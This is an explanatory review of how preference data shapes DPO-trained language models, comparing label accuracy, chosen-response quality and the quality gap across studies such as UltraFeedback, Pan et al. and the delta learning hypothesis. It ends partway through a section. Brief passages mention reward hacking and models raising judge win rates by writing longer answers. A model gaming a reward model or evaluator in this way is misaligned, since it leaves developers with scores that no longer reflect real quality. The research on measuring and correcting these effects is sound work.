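# Response Quality and Label Accuracy in Preference Data: Which Matters More for the Trained Model

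## Preference pairs and how a model learns from them

Developers use preference data in the later stages of training a large language model. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. That response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many pairs makes the model more likely to answer like the chosen responses and less likely to answer like the rejected ones. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention with InstructGPT, the family of models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

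Anyone who builds such a dataset can spend money on the responses, by having stronger models or people write them, or on the labels, by having a better judge compare the responses. Both are expensive. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that the GPT-4o labels used to train the open model Tülu 3 cost about 10,000 US dollars. They also found that a small model could write the chosen responses with about 6% of the computation that the original set of generators needed.

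Researchers disagree about whether improving the responses or the labels helps the trained model more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Geng and colleagues hold that a clear difference between the two responses is enough, even if both are weak. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that picking the right response as chosen matters more than how good the responses are. Huang and Goyal (2025) report in *DCRM* that they got some of their best results when the model being trained had written both responses. The disagreement comes partly from how people build the pairs and partly from how training uses them.

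### From prompt to pair: UltraFeedback

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), or from data derived from it. *UltraFeedback* started with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Some prompts test truthfulness, some come from real conversations with chatbots, and others are standard language-processing tasks.

The team then assembled a pool of 17 generators (the models that write the responses), ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each prompt, they drew four models at random, added a randomly drawn principle to each model's instructions to vary its behaviour, and had each write one response. This produced 255,864 responses, which no later step changes.

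GPT-4 then acted as the judge, meaning a language model that scores responses to produce labels. It read all four responses to a prompt together, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give written reasons. The labels come from these scores. In a separate pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall rating.

Four scored responses allow up to six comparisons per prompt, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in all. Most later work uses only one pair per prompt, a reduction that comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They labeled the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They preferred a random response to the lowest-scored one because it made the data more diverse and the training task harder. The resulting "binarized" set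 has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

So the second step determines the responses and the third determines the labels, but in the last step the judge's scores affect both. They determine which of the four responses enter the pair and which of those is labeled as chosen. A judge that scored at random would pick an average response as chosen, while a perfect judge would pick the best of the four. A better judge in this pipeline therefore improves both the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the chosen responses.

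Labels can also become wrong without any change to the responses. The data-tools company Argilla sorted the pairs by rating and found that some chosen responses had the top overall score of 10 but harshly negative written critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, then built its own version of the pairs from the four aspect scores.

### Imitation, reward models and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, needs no comparison. The model gets a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and training raises the probability of that response by minimising

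$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the response after that prompt. Applied to preference data, SFT means throwing away the rejected responses and imitating the chosen ones. The label then matters only because it picks the response to imitate.

SFT also prepares a model for the methods that do use comparisons. Tunstall and colleagues found that without it, a model could not learn from the preference pairs at all.

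The older way to learn from comparisons has two stages. First, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability that one response beats the other:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the labels in the dataset. In the second stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty, with a strength set by a constant $\beta$,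 keeps it close to a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from.

With a reward model, the language model never trains on the two responses in a pair. The responses affect it only through what the reward model learned from them. This is some reason to expect that good data for a reward model could differ from good data for direct training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: for any reward function, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has a closed form,

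$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can compute the rest of the reward from the language model itself, by measuring how much more probable a response is now than it was under the reference model.

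### The DPO loss, and one pair with its label swapped

Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the log-probability ratio of a response, which compares the model now with the reference model:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reward is then $\beta \rho(y)$, apart from the term that cancels. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \big( \rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) \big)$$

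The margin $m$ measures how far the model has moved toward the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, since training began. The loss decreases as the margin grows.

Training follows the gradient of this loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big)$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight, $\sigma(-m)$, on both. The weight is large when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

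Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, and that partway through training the log-probability ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. If the label is swapped and the texts stay the same, the margin becomes −0.3, the loss rises to about 0.85, and training pushes down the probability of the response it had been pushing up.

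| State of the pair | Margin | Loss | Weight of the push | Response that the update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, either label | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | whichever has the mark |
| Later, correct label | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 | the better one |
| Later, swapped label | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 | the worse one |

At the start of training, a right label and a wrong one have equally strong but opposite effects on the model. Later, in this example, the wrong label's effect is about a third stronger than the right one's, because the formula gives more weight to pairs where the model and the label disagree. It does this whether the mistake is the model's or the labeller's.

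The DPO loss has no term for how good the chosen response is, or for how much better it is than the rejected one. A brilliant answer paired with a terrible one gets the same weight as two nearly identical answers if the two pairs have the same log-probability ratios. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a known limitation, separate from label noise, and describes variants that fix it. One of them, ODPO, requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger difference in quality. In plain DPO, quality can affect training only through the text of the responses, which determines which behaviour becomes more probable.

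The loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin, 0.3, as +2 and −1, but with the first pair the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. This can happen in practice, and Liu and colleagues describe a variant, Cal-DPO, meant to prevent it. It is one reason to doubt that DPO simply trains the model to copy the chosen responses, as SFT does.

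Finally, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If two responses open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence cancel exactly, and the direct push comes only from the text after they diverge. Any systematic difference in that later text, whether in length or in correctness, can teach the model something, even if the developer doesn't care about it.

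### What can vary in a dataset

Five properties of the data recur in the experiments.

Label accuracy is the share of pairs whose chosen response is the better one, and the noise rate is the remaining share. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the standard used to decide which response is better. Cui and colleagues had three people compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single person 59.7% of the time, where chance would give 33%, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The people agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 was no worse than another human labeller. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead used a separate reward model as the standard, and its scores matched the label in 70 to 80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other popular datasets.

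The measured accuracy of preference labels depends on which scorer checks them. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. A developer who wants a helpful model and one who wants a cautious model would count different labels as errors.

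Chosen quality is how good the chosen response is in absolute terms, as scored by a judge or a reward model. The quality gap, which several papers call the "delta", is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A wrong label makes the gap negative. Gaps differ a good deal between datasets. Djuhera and colleagues found that they cluster around zero in HelpSteer, a smaller dataset with human ratings, and spread much wider in UltraFeedback.

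The source of the responses also matters. A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if another model or a person did. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, so they are off-policy for almost every model trained on it today.

The last property is the number of models that generate the responses. Cui and colleagues wanted many, partly to guard against spurious features, such as length or formatting, that predict the label but aren't what the developer wants to teach. If one polished model wrote all the winning responses, its mannerisms would predict the label as well as its competence would. The pool therefore includes models of several sizes from the same family, so that the same style appears in both strong and weak responses.

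### Why one property rarely moves alone

An experimenter who wants to change one of these five and hold the other four fixed can't do so with chosen quality, rejected quality or the gap, because the gap is the difference between the other two. Suppose a judge scores the chosen response 7 and the rejected one 5. If a stronger generator raises the chosen response to 9, the gap grows from 2 to 4. To keep the gap at 2, the experimenter has to raise the rejected response to 7 as well.

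The same swap tends to change the pair's other properties too. A wider gap makes the pair easier to judge, so label accuracy probably rises. If the new generator is not the model in training, the pair also becomes partly off-policy, and its two responses differ in house style. An improvement after such a swap therefore has several possible explanations. Geng and colleagues would attribute it to the wider gap, while Pan and colleagues argue that widening the contrast helps mainly because it tends to improve the chosen responses.

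Changing only the labels leaves the texts the same but still changes the average quality of the chosen and rejected responses. Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each of about 60,000 prompts, and labelled the pairs in two ways. In one version, a reward model compared each pair, and Gemma's response won roughly 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. By the reward model's standard, this fixed rule gets about 30% of the labels wrong. It also halves the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, from 0.0203 to 0.0102 on the reward model's scale, and it must lower average chosen quality, because the chosen response in every flipped pair is the lower-scored one. If the flipped pairs had been random, only about 40% of the gap would have remained, so the fixed rule seems to have been wrong more often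 when the two responses had close scores.

Huang and Goyal built their on-policy datasets by having the model write five responses to each prompt and keeping the best and the worst. The average gaps were 0.028 and 0.042 for two Llama models, wider than in the Gemma–Mistral pairs, for which each model wrote only one response. The datasets therefore differ in authorship, gap and selection method, and any comparison between them reflects all three.

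Filtering a dataset has the same effect. Djuhera and colleagues assembled a mixture, UltraMix, from five existing datasets, keeping mostly pairs whose chosen response scored above the rejected one. Most of those pairs also had to have a well-written prompt and a chosen response with a fairly high score. Models trained on UltraMix beat models trained on the best of the five original datasets, with 30% less data. The recipe is useful for practitioners, but it is weaker evidence on whether label accuracy or response quality matters more, because the filter raised both label accuracy and the quality of chosen responses and also changed the mix of tasks.

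### How the studies measure the result

Many of the studies report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline model's response. A model compared with itself scores 50%. A win rate means little without its baseline. Tunstall and colleagues report a win rate of 95.3% for GPT-4 against the older model text-davinci-003. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports 23.6% for GPT-4 against GPT-4 Turbo.

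The second of those numbers comes from AlpacaEval 2, the most common test in this literature. It has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo both provides the baseline responses and acts as the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better than the baseline, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Judges favor long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how difficult the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two responses. They then set the length difference to zero and compute what the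 win rate would have been. With the same requests for concision and detail, this length-controlled win rate moved only between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also matches human opinion more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses, compared with 0.94 for the raw win rate.

The correction matters a great deal for preference data because chosen and rejected responses often differ in length. A dataset that teaches a model to ramble can still produce a high raw score. Length control does not correct for other habits a judge may favour, such as lists or a confident tone.

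Some studies also change the judge. Huang and Goyal used GPT-4o-mini because it was cheaper, so their AlpacaEval scores are comparable with one another but not with scores from studies that kept GPT-4 Turbo.

The other common measure is an average over a suite of benchmarks, most of which have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and instructions with verifiable constraints. Ivison and colleagues use 11 benchmarks, average them within six categories and then average the categories. Geng and colleagues also use 11, and Djuhera and colleagues take a plain mean over 14. One-point gains on different suites are therefore not equivalent.

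A model's average score can also stay almost the same while its scores on individual benchmarks change a lot. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of only code. Its score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Its average over all 14 benchmarks went from 50.09 to 50.16.

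## The view that the quality of the preferred response decides the result

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses limit how good a DPO-trained model can become, and that the rejected responses matter much less. Part of their argument is that DPO learns only from comparisons in the dataset, so if no pair contains an excellent answer, nothing pushes the model toward one.

They prove a formal version of this, in which a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response can never appear in the data. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem and check it on a real model, using 64 prompts. Two researchers worked on both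 papers. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and an unrelated response barely changed. But a paraphrase of the chosen response also became more probable, so a model can learn something about responses that are only similar to those in the data. When the team took a step on all the pairs at once, many chosen responses became less probable, apparently because the pairs interfered with one another.

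### The model that minimises the DPO loss

Let $p_c(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the response $y$ turns up as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $p_r(y \mid x)$ the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. Pan and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

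We can see why by treating DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses was chosen. For responses $a$ and $b$, the true odds in favour of $a$ are $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$ to $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. The loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of those odds, which happens when $\beta\rho(y)$ equals $\log\,(p_c(y)/p_r(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the model's probabilities gives the formula.

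The result holds without the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, and chosen and rejected responses drawn independently of each other for each prompt. Independence fails in most real datasets. In the usual version of UltraFeedback, for example, the rejected response can't outscore the chosen one, so the quality of one limits the quality of the other.

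Pan and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $p_c$, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. The second is that replacing the rejected responses has little effect if the old and new ones differ only in features that chosen responses almost never have. So if the chosen responses are all competent, it may not matter whether the rejected ones are poor or terrible.

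But dividing by $p_r$ affects the formula's result as much as multiplying by $p_c$. Suppose a prompt has only good and mediocre answers, and the reference model gives each half the time. Good answers make up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. With $\beta = 1$, the best DPO model gives a good answer 79% of the time. With the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, although most of the chosen responses were mediocre. So the theorem supports the claim that the data must contain some good responses. It doesn't show that the trained model can be no better than the average chosen response, a claim that depends on the experiments.

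### When DPO becomes imitation

The second theorem covers a special kind of DPO. The chosen responses stay fixed, perhaps because people or a stronger model wrote them in advance, while the model in training writes a new rejected response at every step. Pan and colleagues prove that the gradient is then approximately that of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left( L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

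where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. In other words, DPO becomes SFT on the chosen responses with a mild penalty for drifting.

This happens because the weight on each pair, $\sigma(-m)$, is close to one half when the margin is small, so the push toward the chosen response is about the SFT gradient times $\beta/2$. The push away from the rejected response averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one, so pushing down every response in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect. The penalty comes from the next term in the approximation of the weight.

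This requires independent chosen and rejected responses, as before, and a $\beta$ small enough to keep the margins near zero. Pan and colleagues note that developers often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. Even with these values, long responses can make the margins too large for the approximation to hold. If the log-probability ratios of the two responses differ by 30, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a margin of 3 and a weight of about 0.05.

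It also matters that the rejected responses are fresh. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained the same starting model on high-scoring chosen responses from other models and low-scoring rejected responses that the starting model had written before training. The average over three benchmarks was 15.9, slightly below the starting model's 16.9, so good chosen responses were not enough to improve the model. The average was 29.4 when each pair still had one response from each source but the scores decided which was chosen. He and colleagues think that training kept suppressing the model's own way of writing, and that the model may have learned to tell the two sources apart by superficial patterns.

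Pan and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing "online DPO", which uses fresh rejected responses, to continued SFT on the same chosen responses. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback prompts, along with those for ordinary DPO, which used the same chosen responses and the worst available response as the rejected one.

| Benchmark | Before training | Continued SFT | Online DPO | Ordinary DPO |
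|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, imitation alone produced nearly all of the improvement. This is probably the best evidence for the view, since SFT never uses the rejected responses. The other benchmarks support it less. Ordinary DPO beat continued SFT by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA and by more than 3 on MMLU and IFEval, so the model does seem to have learned something from the rejected responses. The SFT runs used twice the learning rate of the DPO runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

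### Five tiers of quality

The main experiments start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT but no preference training. Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from the original dataset, a newer version of it and some Mistral models. They scored the responses with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and ranked the five for each prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained on different combinations of these tiers, with $\beta = 0.1$, and averaged three runs for each result.

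| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Mean score of chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 |

With the worst response always rejected, raising the chosen response from low quality to the best added 10.7 points. This also doubled the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so either change could explain the gain. But with the best response always chosen, widening the gap from 2.29 to 7.61 added only 2.9 points. Choosing the best response over a high-quality one also produced a better result than choosing a high-quality response over the worst, 33.6 to 30.9, even though the gap was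 less than half as large. If the gap were the main influence, widening it should have added more points, and the pairs with the larger gap should have produced the better result.

The pattern was similar but weaker on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.2 to 20.9, while changing the rejected ones moved it between 19.2 and 20.9. Every model trained on this smaller dataset, even those trained on the best chosen responses, scored below the starting model on IFEval.

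Pan and colleagues describe the improvement from better chosen responses as universal and see no steady trend from changing the rejected ones. Their UltraFeedback results don't fit this description perfectly. GSM8K and IFEval scores dipped when the chosen response went from low to medium quality. When the best response was always chosen, AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval scores rose at every step as the rejected response got worse. Changing either the chosen or the rejected response moved the GSM8K score by at most 1.8 points. The chosen response mattered much more than the rejected one mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares open-ended answers.

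### Separating quality from the gap

Pan and colleagues separated the two factors more carefully by building four datasets from UltraFeedback, combining high or low chosen quality with a large or small gap. With a gap of about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, higher-quality chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0, a gain of 8.7 points. With a gap of about 1.4, they raised it from 21.3 to 28.4, a gain of 7.1 points.

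The same four datasets give gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points for a larger gap between chosen and rejected responses, but those figures overstate its effect because the chosen responses in the large-gap datasets also scored higher, by 0.6 points on the reward model's scale in one comparison and 1.4 in the other. Pan and colleagues therefore added two datasets that kept the same chosen responses and changed the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 then added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8.

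Keeping the gap constant means improving the rejected responses too, so the 7.1 and 8.7 points are, strictly speaking, the effect of improving both responses. It still seems reasonable to credit the chosen response, because improving the rejected responses alone did not help in the tier experiments. A more serious limitation is that none of the datasets had an average gap below 1.3, so the swaps provide little evidence about pairs in which the two responses are almost equally good. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has nothing to learn when the chosen and rejected distributions are the same, but claim that a wider gap brings little extra benefit once the contrast is large enough.

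### Other measures of quality and other models

He et al. provide a check on whether this result depends on one reward model's scores. They started from the same model but measured quality differently, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score each response from 0 to 9. They kept the distribution of score gaps the same and varied the score of the chosen response. Models trained on pairs with a chosen score of 8 or more beat those trained on pairs with a chosen score of 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, and by 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2. The finding held when they repeated key experiments with UltraFeedback prompts and a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

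In the same study, gaps of 2 or 3 points outperformed a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. This fits the idea that a moderate contrast is enough, but it also suggests that very bad rejected responses can do harm, which Pan and colleagues did not find on AlpacaEval.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the evidence to four other starting models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model wrote 200 responses to every prompt, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, the team calculated the mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They trained on all 21 possible pairings. When the rejected response was the one closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, the AlpacaEval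 score rose as the chosen response improved.

However, the rejected response mattered much more here than in Pan and colleagues' experiments. With the chosen response held at $\mu + 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.63 when the rejected response was at $\mu + \sigma$ and 48.18 when it was at $\mu - 2\sigma$. The first pairing was probably too close to learn from; Xiao and colleagues saw the training loss stall on a similarly close pairing. So the quality of the chosen response matters most only if the two responses already differ enough.

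Newer work gives the gap a larger role. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to a perfect reward model and found that pairs with larger gaps consistently trained better models, with DPO and other methods. The 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often did as well as the full dataset. Pan and colleagues could reply that selecting for a large gap also tends to select better chosen responses. But Pan and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who got strong models from weak chosen responses.

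### Producing better chosen responses

If the view is right, developers should focus on finding better chosen responses. One way is to sample many responses and keep the best. Pan and colleagues think that sampling more responses helps mainly because it improves the chosen response.

Kim and colleagues analysed this in a simplified setting where the response is a number, which the model produces as a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the reward is higher the closer the number is to the right answer. They compared pairs of random responses with pairs in which one response was random and the other was the best of $K$ samples. When the model is far from the right answer, the best-of-$K$ method raises both an upper bound on the size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss, which should make training faster. The curvature advantage disappears close to the right answer.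 In a simulation with 32 input variables, using the best of 8 samples led to faster learning and a smaller final error than using random pairs.

They then tried the method on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The model wrote 16 new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best from these and the original chosen response. The rejected responses stayed the same. A second round repeated the process with the newly trained model. To compare two models, they drew eight responses from each and counted a win for the model whose best response scored higher.

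The first round's model beat a model trained on the original data 52.7% of the time, and the second round's model beat it 58.6% of the time. Some of the second figure comes from the extra training, since the second round's model won 54.1% of the time against a model that also trained for two rounds but without improved responses.

These gains are modest, and the reward model that selected the training data also decided the winners. On independent benchmarks, the second-round model did worse than the model trained on the original data, scoring 68.6 rather than 76.2 on IFEval and 77.0 rather than 80.5 on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, but a drop of more than seven points on IFEval is still concerning. Besides changing the quality of the chosen responses, the experiment widened their gap with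 the rejected responses and took the new chosen responses from the model being trained.

Prompts affect the chosen responses too. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) builds on Pan and colleagues' argument by finding that better prompts improve both the best and the worst responses in a sample. With a poor prompt, even a large sample may contain no good response to choose.

Tülu 3 (2024) took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, and produced new responses and labels with its own pipeline, which used more recent generators than UltraFeedback did. DPO on the new versions gave better models than DPO on the originals. Because the responses and labels changed together, this result can't show which of them helped. Another experiment hints that it was the responses. When a set of UltraFeedback responses was kept fixed and labeled by five different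 judges, the trained models' average benchmark scores only ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. But all five judges were capable models, so the experiment didn't test the effect of bad labels.

### One reward model for quality and labels

The experiments that measure the tiers and the gap all use the same starting model and define quality by the same reward model's scores. Pan et al. defend this choice of scorer with a comparison on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge disagreed. Selecting data with the reward model gave better DPO results, though they give no figures. He et al. found the opposite with the same reward model. Labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct led to scores 1.4 points higher on average than the reward model's labels, even though the reward model did better on a standard test of judging ability.

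Pan and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the chosen response in each pair, so every label in every dataset was correct by that model's scores. They therefore never varied label accuracy and can't say how it compares with chosen quality. Labels still matter on their view, because wrong labels lower chosen quality. Swapping the labels on a fifth of the best-and-worst pairs would lower the mean score of the chosen responses from −0.93 to about −2.5, roughly two-thirds of the way down to the "high" tier.

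## The view that the difference between the two responses decides the result

Geng and colleagues found that models improved when trained on responses no better than those the models could already write. Their explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is worth imitating.

Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

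1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already do, so SFT on it would harm the model or at best not help.
2. Preference training on the pair lifts the model beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$, the quality of the better response.

Geng and colleagues tried to show that such pairs exist, which takes only one good example. They also tried to show that the gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of the chosen one, which requires comparing many datasets.

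### Training on responses worse than the model's own

They first removed the strongest generators from UltraFeedback, which were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. These had Chatbot Arena ratings above 1100, roughly the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The best remaining generator was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks.

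| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The DPO gains are small, but SFT on the same chosen responses made performance much worse. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the 8B model's score from 24.9 to 26.3, while SFT lowered it to 8.9.

Some of the chosen responses in this experiment may still have been better than Llama's own. A generator that is weaker overall can write the better answer to a particular prompt, and the chosen response was the highest-scored of those available.

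In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings, checked the count with a program, and collected 16,384 training examples. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per response when asked to include some.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
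|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT raised the number of headings the model wrote only when the training responses had more headings than the model's own. DPO raised it greatly even though all the training responses had fewer. DPO on pairs with equal heading counts had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference in headings between the two responses rather than from DPO itself.

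The 81.1 figure shows a risk as well as a success, because the trained model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but not when to stop. When the difference between two responses only roughly matches what the developer wants, a model that extrapolates from that difference can behave in ways the developer doesn't want.

A third experiment ruled out better chosen responses as the cause of gains in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model then trained with its own answers as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected, so no chosen response could be better than what it already wrote. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain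 is small, but the model improved on most of the eight benchmarks.

### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Pan and colleagues used. The developers of Tülu 3 had drawn responses from 22 generators, including models with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family write every rejected one. They used size-based labelling, so no judge looked at the responses.

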